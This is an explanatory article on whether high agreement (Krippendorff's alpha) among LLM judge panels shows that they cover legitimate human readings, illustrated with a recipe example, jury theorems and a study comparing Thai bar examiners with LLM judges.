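# Does high agreement among LLM judges show that they cover the range of legitimate human readings?

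## Judge panels, agreement scores and differing human readings

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels an answer in place of a human rater. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, use LLM judges for summaries, advice, essays, open-ended conversation and other answers that a program cannot check against a key. Many benchmarks have several models, called a judge panel or jury, grade the same answers independently, and publish a figure for how closely the grades agree. One such figure is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from the study of human raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

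Qualified people often disagree about the same answers, and sometimes each of them has a good reason, as when two law examiners give different marks to one bar-exam essay. If models from five companies give nearly the same grades, alpha is high and the grades presumably reflect something in the answers. But the high alpha still needs an explanation if qualified people disagree about those answers.

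### What a judge does, and why benchmarks use several

An LLM judge works from a prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) uses a typical template. It contains the task given to the tested model, the model's response, a reference answer that deserves the top score, and a rubric, or written scoring instructions. The rubric names the quality to assess and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score.

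Some judges get less guidance. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) distinguish between scoring an answer against a reference, choosing the better of two answers, and rating one answer on its own. The last leaves the most to the judge because, beyond whatever the prompt specifies, the grade depends on the model's "internal model of what a quality output is".

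The standard practice in 2024 was to use GPT-4 as the only judge. Verga and colleagues objected that it was expensive and that judges tend to favour their own output, so they replaced it with three smaller models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the panel's verdicts matched those of human annotators with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters) of 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper to run. These models are now out of date, but the reasoning still holds. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) identifies the choice of model as the biggest source of disagreement between judges that differ in prompt, rating scale and model, so a benchmark with one judge reflects that model's particular tendencies.

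Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the appeal of judge panels to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which says that if every voter does better than chance and all vote independently, the accuracy of the majority vote rises towards certainty as the group grows. The independence condition is hard to meet. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries built from Qwen3 alone, on a test of instruction following. Juries of mixed models also fell short of the accuracy that independent voting would give.

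To turn a panel's grades into a benchmark score, a pooling rule first reduces the judges' grades for each answer to a single grade, and the benchmark then averages those grades over all its items. Verga and colleagues used a vote when the verdict was correct or incorrect, and the mean when judges rated from 1 to 5. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that selects and weights the judges separately for each item. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, offers a trimmed mean, which drops extreme grades, and a statistical test for outliers to identify "rogue judges".

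Pooling judges' verdicts loses information because a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. A judge that consistently applied an unusual but defensible interpretation would also look statistically much like an unreliable one. Verga and colleagues compare their method to pooling human annotations, which averages out people's subjective biases as well as their mistakes. That description is fair only if the differences between raters are all noise, with no reasoned disagreement among them.

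The pooled score doesn't show how much the judges differ, so developers report agreement separately. *LLM-FACETS* treats high variance among judges as a sign that an assessment is contested. Low variance is much weaker evidence that nobody would contest the grade.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which people sort texts such as newspaper articles or speeches into categories. The researcher needs to know whether other people would have sorted them the same way, and raw percentage agreement is a poor measure of this. In their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of the items.

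Alpha corrects for this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average difference between grades that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the average difference between grades drawn at random from the whole pool, whichever items they came from. If raters differ on the same item as much as random pairs of grades differ, Dₒ/Dₑ is 1 and alpha is 0. If they never differ on the same item, alpha is 1. This correction can make alpha much lower than the raw agreement rate. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095.

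The formula works equally well for human and machine raters, applies to any number of them, and can handle missing grades. Panel alpha is alpha among the LLM judges only, and human alpha is alpha among the human raters only.

What counts as a "difference" depends on the version of alpha:

- Nominal alpha treats grades as names. Two grades match or they do not, so 4 against 5 is as bad as 1 against 5.
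- Ordinal alpha treats grades as ranks. The distance between two ranks depends on how many of the grades in the data lie between them, counting half of those at each end, and the formula squares that number.
- Interval alpha treats grades as quantities and squares the gap. A disagreement of 4 against 5 counts as 1, and a disagreement of 1 against 5 counts as 16.

The choice between nominal, ordinal and interval alpha can change how reliable a dataset appears. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five observers rated 40 newspaper articles about an election on a four-point scale, from the challenger as a sure loser to the challenger as a likely winner. The same ratings give a nominal alpha of 0.48 but ordinal and interval alphas of 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step apart. A published alpha for 1-to-5 grades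 is therefore hard to interpret if the version isn't stated.

Most people compare an alpha value with two thresholds, 0.80 and 0.667. Artstein and Poesio trace these thresholds to a 1980 book by Krippendorff, which the computational linguist Jean Carletta brought into language research in 1996. Values above 0.8 counted as good reliability, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had offered the lower figure very cautiously. In a 2004 book, he described 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as "the lowest conceivable limit" (quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*). Elsewhere in that book, he called even 0.800 a pretty low standard.

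Neither threshold comes from a derivation. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 went with annotation of reasonable quality. They doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and they call deciding on an adequate level "little more than a black art". Agreement scores are also subject to sampling error. For the election articles, Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true ordinal alpha is below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. The thresholds are rules of thumb about human coders, and whether they carry over to a panel of language models is an open question, since the models may have far more in common with one another than recruited coders do.

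### Reliability and validity

Alpha measures reliability, which is whether raters give the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what it should. Low reliability undermines validity, because when raters conflict, either some of them are wrong or the scoring scheme does not suit the material. But high reliability does not establish validity because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

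*Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy. Stability means that one rater gives the same scores when rating again. Replicability means that different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, produce the same scores. Accuracy means that the scores match a trusted standard. Panel alpha measures replicability at best. Researchers usually lack a trusted standard, so they rely on agreement instead.

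Yamauchi and colleagues found that an LLM judge can remain consistent while its scores correlate less with human scores. They had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times and computed alpha over the five runs, so their alpha measures the stability of one judge. With the full prompt, alpha was 0.908 and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. They then removed the reference answer and the detailed scoring criteria, leaving a prompt that named only general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Alpha fell only slightly, to 0.896, while the correlation fell to 0.487. For a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, alpha fell from 0.806 to 0.758 and the correlation from 0.641 to 0.346. These results show that a judge can keep to a stable standard without a detailed rubric, but because the experiment used repeated runs rather than a panel, it cannot show that different models would share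 the same fallback standard.

When judges agree, who they are matters as much as how closely they agree. Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. These two will agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reliable in the technical sense, but when they do agree, the investor has more reason to be confident. A panel of similar judges easily reaches a high alpha, but each agreement gives less reason for confidence.

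### Why qualified people disagree

Suppose a cookery website asks experienced home cooks to score recipes from 1 to 5 on whether they are "quick to make". One recipe is a stew that needs ten minutes of chopping and then six hours in a slow cooker. The cooks give it different scores, which could happen for three different reasons.

One cook gives the stew a 5 because she misread "six hours" as "six minutes". The misreading is an error, and she would withdraw the score once somebody pointed it out.

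Another cook understands "quick" just as his neighbour does and ranks the recipes in the same order, but he scores nearly all of them a point lower. The two differ in severity, as the optimistic and pessimistic analysts do. This difference appears across all sorts of recipes, and a researcher can correct for much of it by adjusting for each rater's average.

The last two cooks disagree about what the question means. One counts the time from opening the fridge to eating and gives the stew a 1, while the other counts only the time she has to spend working and gives it a 5. Each can explain her score and would score the next slow-cooker recipe the same way. They have different readings, where a reading is a consistent way of applying a rubric or interpreting an item. Adjusting for severity will not reconcile them, because they agree on most recipes, such as a ten-minute omelette, which is quick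 on both counts. The stew is a contested item, one on which the two readings lead to different scores.

Krippendorff's guide lists these sources of disagreement: inconsistency within a single coder, leanings towards particular categories, and differences in how coders interpret the documents or the instructions. Alpha combines them all in Dₒ, the observed disagreement.

For a long time, researchers usually treated all of Dₒ as a nuisance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) and Plank (2022) are the standard references for another view, and Kohli cites both for the claim that disagreement about language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is systematic and not just noise. If a new group of raters would divide in much the same way, the division is a fact about the item, and a dataset that records only the most common label loses that information. *How Many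 Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. When judges are scored against the majority label, one that picks the second label is marked just as wrong as one that picks the third, even though three times as many people chose the second.

None of this makes every disagreement respectable. Some label variation is information, and some of it is people clicking the wrong button.

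### What makes a reading legitimate

A reading is legitimate if the rubric permits it and a qualified rater holds it and applies it consistently. Counting the stew's total time and counting only its working time are both legitimate readings of "quick to make". Marking the stew down because one dislikes stew is not, since "quick to make" doesn't refer to taste. A cook who counts total time for recipes he dislikes and working time for recipes he likes doesn't have a legitimate reading either, because he applies neither rule consistently. If 70% of the qualified cooks count total time, working time is the minority reading but is still legitimate.

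There is a serious case against counting minority readings in a benchmark. People who compare two models on it want the score to mean one thing, and the benchmark's designers are entitled to decide what that is. If they write "quick means under thirty minutes from start to finish" into the rubric, the cook who counts only working time no longer holds a legitimate reading, because she is misapplying the instructions. Krippendorff's guide tends to support this view. It states that for data to be reliable, there should be no ambiguity about what each data point means, and that confusion among coders is a reason to revise the instructions.

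Specifying the intended reading in the prompt can also improve a judge's agreement with humans. Verga and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than smaller models at checking whether an answer contained the reference answer. They suspected that it was instead using its own background knowledge to judge whether the answer was true. When they told it not to overthink and to ignore the answer's wider factual accuracy, its kappa with the human annotators rose from 0.627 to 0.725. GPT-4 had apparently been reading the task differently from the annotators, and the added instruction removed much of that difference.

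A benchmark may properly fix one reading, and nobody can then fault the panel for leaving out the others. But designers have to write that reading down. If the rubric contains only the words "quick to make", both readings remain open, even if every judge counted total time. For some qualities, fixing a reading would also change what the benchmark measures. If a rubric defined "helpful" or "persuasive" narrowly enough to end all argument, the score might have little to do with what users find helpful or persuasive.

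The same guide by Krippendorff asks for enough coders to "embrace the diversity of stakeholders", and warns that choosing coders among close acquaintances produces deceptively high agreement. Language models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so their agreement may be deceptively high for a similar reason.

### Three explanations of a high panel alpha

In the recipe example, the rubric contains only "quick to make". Of the cooks, 70% read this as total time and 30% as working time, while a panel of LLM judges scores a few hundred recipes with an alpha of 0.85. The judges' high agreement could have at least three explanations.

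The first possibility is that the panel's scores cover every legitimate human reading, including the minority one, with some judges counting total time and others counting working time. Alpha can stay high in that case only if the contested recipes are rare or the two readings lead to similar scores, because judges who divided over many stews as sharply as the cooks do would lower alpha.

Convergence on the majority reading would produce the same figure more easily. If every judge counts total time, the pooled scores match what most cooks think and leave out the view of the other 30%. That is a success for a benchmark that aims only to predict the majority verdict, but for one that claims to represent expert judgement in general, it is an omission that cannot be detected from alpha.

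The remaining possibility is that the judges converge on a standard of their own. Perhaps they all respond to the number of steps in the recipe, which no cook was thinking about. Recipes with few steps tend to be quick on either reading, so the panel could track human scores quite well across the whole collection and be wrong mainly on the contested items. Judges do sometimes depart from human opinion together. Kohli compared nine judges from seven model families with the majority label of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 language-inference items. All nine judges disagreed with that label on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these shared departures may match what a minority of the annotators chose, but a comparison with the majority label alone cannot show which ones.

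## What alpha can and cannot show in principle

To work through the recipe example by hand, suppose the website now asks three experienced cooks only to pass or fail ten recipes as "quick to make". Two cooks count total time and pass any recipe that takes at most 45 minutes. The third counts working time and passes any recipe that needs at most 15 minutes of work. Four recipes, including the ten-minute omelette, pass on both readings, and four others, including croissants, fail on both.

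The remaining two recipes are contested. The slow-cooker stew takes ten minutes of work but six hours in all, so it gets two fails and one pass. The risotto is ready in half an hour but needs constant stirring, so it gets two passes and one fail.

### Five panels and ten recipes

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the fraction of pairs of cooks who differ on a recipe, averaged over all ten recipes. All three cooks agree on the eight clear recipes. On each of the two contested recipes, one cook differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. Dₒ is therefore (2/3 + 2/3)/10, or 4/30.

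The expected disagreement, Dₑ, comes from the whole pool of 30 grades, which holds 15 passes and 15 fails. Draw any grade, and 15 of the 29 left are of the opposite kind, so Dₑ is 15/29 (Krippendorff's formula gives it as 450/870). Then

α = 1 − (4/30)/(15/29) ≈ 0.74

Now let three LLM judges grade the same recipes. The table gives alpha for five possible panels.

| How the judges grade | Risotto | Stew | Alpha | Readings covered |
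|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two count total time, one counts working time | 2 pass, 1 fail | 1 pass, 2 fail | 0.74 | Both |
| All count total time | 3 pass | 3 fail | 1.00 | Majority only |
| All count working time | 3 fail | 3 pass | 1.00 | Minority only |
| All count the steps in the recipe | 3 pass | 3 pass | 1.00 | Neither |
| All count total time, with two slips on clear recipes | 3 pass | 3 fail | 0.74 | Majority only |

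The panel that counts steps passes both contested recipes because both have few steps, but no cook passed both. In the panel with slips, one judge wrongly fails the omelette and another wrongly passes the croissants. These two errors produce as many disagreeing pairs as the cooks' dispute over the risotto and the stew, and they leave the pool at 15 passes and 15 fails. Alpha is therefore identical, even though the panel does not cover the working-time reading at all.

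So neither a high alpha nor a low one shows coverage. But if we know that the set contains contested recipes, and each judge gives one grade per recipe, then an alpha of exactly 1.00 means that the panel has left out at least one reading, though alpha alone doesn't show which.

Even a panel that matches the cooks' split on every recipe can leave out one of their readings. Suppose one judge is alone in failing the risotto, and a different judge is alone in passing the stew. The counts in the table's top row stay the same, and so does alpha, but no judge applies the working-time reading. One judge fails both contested recipes, another passes both, and the third counts total time. Alpha does not reflect this because it is calculated without regard to who gave which grade. Hayes and Krippendorff require a good reliability measure to have this property, so that the result does not depend on which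 individuals did the rating.

Alpha can even rise while the correlation with human scores falls. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed only the reference answer from GPT-4o's prompt, alpha across GPT-4o's repeated runs rose slightly, to 0.921, while its correlation with human scores fell to 0.638. When they removed the scoring criteria instead, asking GPT-4o to reason in writing before scoring raised alpha from 0.818 to 0.909, but raised the correlation only from 0.570 to 0.591.

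### Why coverage and unanimity conflict

A judge that gives the stew a single grade can express only one reading of "quick". For both readings to appear in the panel's grades, at least one judge has to pass the stew and at least one has to fail it. If k judges out of m give the minority grade, the share of pairs that disagree on that item is

2k(m − k) / m(m − 1)

The share of judge pairs that disagree is zero only when all the judges give the same reading, which leaves the other reading unrepresented. A bigger panel reduces this conflict between agreement and coverage but doesn't remove it. One dissenter among nine judges puts 8 of the 36 pairs in disagreement, or 22%, compared with 67% for one among three. But if a third of the cooks hold the dissenting reading, one judge in nine under-represents it. Representing it proportionally takes three dissenters, which raises disagreement to 50%.

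Disagreement on contested items limits how high alpha can be. Suppose three judges rate a large collection, agreeing on every clear item and splitting two to one on every contested one. If they give equal numbers of passes and fails, Dₑ is about one half and alpha is about 1 − 4c/3, where c is the share of contested items. Alpha can then exceed 0.80 only if c is below 15%, and 0.95 only if c is below 4%.

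Suppose the website's developers consider an alpha of 0.74 too low and adjust the working-time judge's prompt until it fails the stew like the others. Alpha rises to 0.87, past the customary threshold of 0.80. The adjusted judge now fails both the stew and the risotto, so it no longer applies either reading consistently. If the developers also make it agree with the others on the risotto, alpha reaches 1.00 and no judge applies the minority reading. Choosing judges for their agreement with the majority human grade could also remove the minority reading, even if no one changes a prompt.

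Raising alpha sometimes removes only error. In the panel with slips, correcting the omelette and the croissants also takes alpha from 0.74 to 1.00. The developers need to know whether the disagreement they are removing is error or a difference between legitimate readings.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, argue that human coders sometimes disagree because the text supports more than one classification. They call this valid disagreement, and warn that forcing coders to agree risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity". One of their examples is a comment on an Israeli news site early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses had not yet been infected and died. The comment may allude to a conspiracy theory, but coders can't tell from the text whether it does.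 A rule that admits only explicit references would make coders agree, but it would exclude most of what the researchers wanted to measure, because only a tiny fraction of comments in the study that supplied the example were unambiguous.

Removing some disagreements of this sort does no harm. During the 2020 US election campaign, the politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Donald Trump "will likely not win". A coder could record that as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory, and the two mean the same thing. Baden and colleagues settled such cases with a tie-breaking rule, though they note that these rules multiply and introduce errors. The stew example is different because the two grades express different views about what makes a recipe quick.

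Letting each judge record more than one interpretation would avoid the conflict. If every judge reported that the stew "fails on total time and passes on working time", the panel would be unanimous and would cover both readings. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, extended alpha to data in which a coder may put the same passage into several categories. A benchmark that collects one number per answer does not record multiple interpretations, and a compromise grade would not capture them either. If all the judges gave the stew 3 out of 5, they would agree perfectly on a score that neither kind of cook would give.

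### What one alpha for all items leaves out

Dₒ is an average over items, so a reader of the final figure cannot tell which items the raters disagreed on. Calculating alpha separately for the clear and the contested recipes does separate the two panels that scored 0.74:

| Panel | All ten recipes | Eight clear recipes | Two contested recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two count total time, one counts working time | 0.74 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
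| All count total time, with two slips | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Krippendorff points out that when a researcher pools several categories into one alpha, high reliability in one may offset low reliability in another, and he suggests computing alpha for subsets of categories. The same idea works for subsets of items, but finding out which items are contested first requires grades from qualified people.

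Even then, a separate alpha shows where judges disagree but not why. In the divided panel, three judges each apply a definite rule without error and produce an alpha of −0.11, although a value near zero usually suggests that raters cannot tell the items apart or are grading at random. Three judges who tossed coins over the risotto and the stew could easily produce the same value.

Alpha also depends on the other items in the collection. Suppose the divided panel always treats the risotto and the stew as before, with full coverage. If 90 more clear recipes are added, half of them quick and half slow, alpha rises from 0.74 to 0.97. If the collection stays at ten recipes but all eight clear ones are quick, passes dominate the pool, expected disagreement shrinks, and alpha drops to 0.28. Artstein and Poesio discuss this as the prevalence problem, in which high values are very hard to get when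 most items belong to one category.

The version with a hundred recipes is the most worrying for benchmarks. A panel that covers both readings scores 0.97 there, and a panel that omits the minority reading scores 1.00. Few people would suspect from those scores that the panels differ in any important way.

### When agreement is evidence of a right answer

The Condorcet jury theorem shows why people have good reason to trust a unanimous panel on a question with a definite answer, such as whether a recipe contains nuts. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine say the recipe contains nuts, the odds that it does are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1.

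If the judges are instead nine copies of one judge that is also right 70% of the time, they always agree. Their unanimity therefore adds no evidence beyond a single verdict, and the odds that they are right are 7 to 3.

Alpha ranks the less accurate of these two panels higher. Any two of the independent judges disagree on 42% of recipes, which gives an alpha of only about 0.16 if half the recipes contain nuts. The copies have an alpha of 1.00, but their majority is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the independent judges. Agreement among independent judges is strong evidence that they are right, but judges with this error rate rarely all agree unless something other than the truth is causing them to agree.

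Judges that work separately can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that votes can be statistically dependent even when voters don't influence one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but those who have seen the same misleading evidence will still tend to make the same error. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, jurors respond to a shared body of evidence and not directly to the defendant's guilt or innocence. Adding jurors then gives a better estimate of how people interpret that evidence, but it doesn't correct the verdict if the evidence is misleading.

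LLM judges share more than the answer they are judging. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes. Kohli estimated that nine judges carried about two votes' worth of information, which suggests how much this overlap can matter.

A revised jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for such common causes. It accepts that on some questions the shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters still makes the majority more accurate, but only up to a limit. That limit is the share of questions on which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer. If the judges' common training and prompt favour the right answer on 80% of items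 and the wrong one on 20%, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% but doesn't exceed it, however many judges are added.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that combine judges' votes as if they were independent. In the case they construct, every judge does better than chance, but on one class of items the judges sometimes choose the wrong label together. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as decisive evidence, and its error rate stays constant as the panel grows. A method that models how the judges depend on one another can bring the error rate towards zero. The case is theoretical and doesn't show how often real panels behave this way.

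For pairs of models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, both accept about 2.1%, four times as many. The maximum is 5%, when the first model makes all of the second model's errors too. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for models' text answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. In their tests of 15 open-weight models on five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

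Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. They used simple classifiers to extract verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered more than differences in family. The study used true-or-false claims, so the figures may not carry over to judges scoring essays or advice.

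### Questions with more than one right answer

The nuts example depends on there being a fact about nuts. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems. Critics often object that in politics there is no truth to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this depends partly on how the question is worded. Whether British voters "prefer" to stay in the European Union is a question about preference, while whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to be a question about fact. The 2016 referendum asked what the UK "should" do, which people can take in more than one way.

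The question "Is this recipe quick to make?" has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the trouble in politics is often an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact, and that jury theorems still apply once someone resolves the ambiguity. The stew takes more than 45 minutes in total but needs less than 15 minutes of work. Either reading gives the rubric question a right answer, which is no for total time and yes for working time.

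Suppose nine fully independent judges all fail the stew because they count total time. Their agreement is strong evidence that the stew takes longer than 45 minutes. It is also some evidence that total time is the most common way to understand "quick", since each judge arrived at that reading separately. But it is not evidence that the working-time reading is mistaken.

Applying the theorem without first resolving the ambiguity means counting the minority's reading as error. The entry describes a version for grades, which the philosopher Michael Morreau proved in 2021. In this version, the median grade becomes more likely to be the true grade as independent graders join, provided each grader's tendency to overrate or underrate is small enough. If the stew's "true" grade is 1 out of 5, based on total time, then the cook who gives it 5 for its ten minutes of work counts as overrating it. The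 mathematics is sound, but choosing 1 as the true grade assumes that total time is the right reading.

### Where reproducibility is the aim

Hayes and Krippendorff present alpha as a test of reproducibility, so its defenders can fairly say that it was never meant to measure coverage. For many purposes, reproducibility is what matters. If the website offers a filter for meals "ready in 45 minutes", a judge that lets the stew through because it needs little attention is making an error that should be fixed. An exam board has an even stronger reason to want reproducibility, since two candidates who write the same answer should not get different marks because they had different examiners. In both cases, disagreement among the judges is a sign that some of them are not applying the chosen reading.

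A low alpha is also weak evidence that a panel covers the range of legitimate readings, because the judges may disagree out of carelessness. Anyone who treats their disagreement as information has to show that it is more than noise.

Baden and colleagues accept this burden and require valid disagreement to be replicable. Krippendorff likewise holds that other analysts must be able to replicate even multiple interpretations of a text. The remaining difference is over what should recur. Alpha is ordinarily used to check whether different raters give the same grade, but a contested item requires checking whether a new group of cooks would again split about two to one over the stew.

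A high alpha is also evidence of reproducibility only among similar raters. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for raters who are "common enough to be found elsewhere", because agreement is measured to learn whether another set of raters could have supplied the same data. A high alpha among trained coders supports the expectation that other coders with similar training would agree with them. Among language models, it supports the same expectation about similar models, and extending it to experienced cooks requires grades from experienced cooks.

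## A direct test on Thai bar-exam essays

The recipe panels show what alpha could hide, but they are invented, and real judges might behave differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges the same essays to grade. The examiners disagreed sharply about three of the essays, so the researchers could check whether the judges divided in the same way.

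### Fifteen essays, three examiners and 26 judges

The essays came from a mock exam in early 2026 with three questions on partnership and company law. The examiners wrote the questions and reference answers before anyone sat the exam, so no language model could have been trained on them. Of the fifty candidates, forty-two were law students or practitioners preparing for the bar, and eight were language models. The researchers mixed in the models' answers without telling the examiners.

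Examiner A graded all 50 answers to question 1, examiner B those to question 2 and examiner C those to question 3. The researchers then picked five candidates and had the other two examiners grade each of their answers as well. This gave 15 answers, labelled C1 to C15, with scores from all three examiners.

The LLM judges graded the same 15 answers as the humans. Both groups worked from the question, the reference answer, the Bar Council's grading regulation and the candidate's answer, and no rater saw another's score. Each judge returned a tier, a score and a one-paragraph justification. Before any scoring, the researchers chose three main judges from different companies (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) for closer study. They also ran 23 other models to check whether the results held more widely.

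The examiners did not discuss sample answers before grading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left this step out on purpose, because it would have removed the differences they wanted to measure and because Thai bar examiners do not normally do it.

### What the grading rules leave open

The regulation has eight tiers. An answer's tier depends on whether its conclusion matches the reference answer and on how good its reasoning is.

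| Reasoning | Conclusion matches | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

The regulation does not define "acceptable" or "good", so examiners rely on their training and experience. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, this usually causes no trouble, because examiners agree that an answer belongs in the lower tiers if it omits a decisive section of the Civil and Commercial Code. Grading is harder when a candidate reaches the right conclusion with sensible reasoning but does not cite the decisive section. No rule determines whether such reasoning is "unusable", which earns at most 1, or "good", which earns at least 7.

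This case comes from Question 2, in which the shareholders of the company Jipatha Electricals replace its directors. The company registers the change, but the Royal Gazette has not yet published it. In part (a), two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them, and the seller wants the company to pay. In part (b), two of the new directors order refrigerators from another seller, and the company refuses delivery, arguing that the two were not yet lawful directors.

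The company loses on both parts, which carry five marks each. In part (a), Section 1023/1 is decisive because it stops a company from using its directors' lack of authority against an outsider who acted in good faith. In part (b), the new directors already had authority, because publication only gives notice of the change.

### One answer and six grades

The candidate who wrote answer C1 reached both conclusions. On part (a), the candidate argued that outsiders could not have known about the change before its publication, that buying refrigerators was within the company's purpose under Section 66, and that the law therefore protected the seller. The answer does not mention Section 1023/1.

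Examiner A gave the answer 1 out of 10, commenting that it omitted the decisive provision and did not set out the good-faith exception. Examiner B gave it 7, because the reasoning supported the conclusion and Section 1023/1 was implicit in it. Examiner C gave it 8. Claude gave it 5.5, Gemini 6 and GPT-5.4 Pro 5.5. All three LLM judges noted the missing section and put the answer in the "acceptable" tier, which none of the examiners used.

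The table gives the scores for the five cross-graded answers to question 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat C1, C2 and C3 as contested. The other two appear to be C8 and C9, since their scores reproduce the published alphas for the question.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (contested) | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
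| C2 (contested) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 (contested) | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

### Agreement with and without the contested answers

Across all 15 answers, the three main judges agreed with one another much more closely than the three examiners did. Nearly all of the difference came from question 2.

| Answers | Examiners' alpha | Main judges' alpha |
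|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Question 1 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 pooled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All except C1, C2 and C3 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Computing the interval version of alpha from the published scores reproduces the main figures. This version squares the gaps between raters' scores, so the six- and seven-point gaps on C1 weigh heavily. Replacing examiner A with any of the main judges also raises alpha greatly. Alpha is at most 0.49 for every three-rater panel that includes A, and at least 0.63 for every human, machine or mixed panel without A.

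With only 15 answers, these figures are imprecise. The researchers resampled the answers 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and found a 95% interval for alpha of −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges. The judges' alpha was higher in 98.5% of the resamples. This method treats the answers as independent, but all three contested ones respond to the same question. A new exam might contain no such question, or several, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about other exams.

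### The wider panel

Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified all 26 judges by each judge's average score on C1, C2 and C3. Examiner A gave these answers scores from 1 to 2, while B and C gave them scores from 6 to 8. The researchers grouped a judge with A if its average was 3 or less, within one point of A's range, and with B and C if it was 5 or more.

Under this rule, 22 of the 26 judges fell on the majority side, three fell in between, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, fell on the minority side. The 22 included large and small models, cheap and expensive ones, and models from many companies. The main pattern depends little on the exact cutoffs. Assigning each judge to the side with the nearer average moves the three in between to the majority side, which then has 25.

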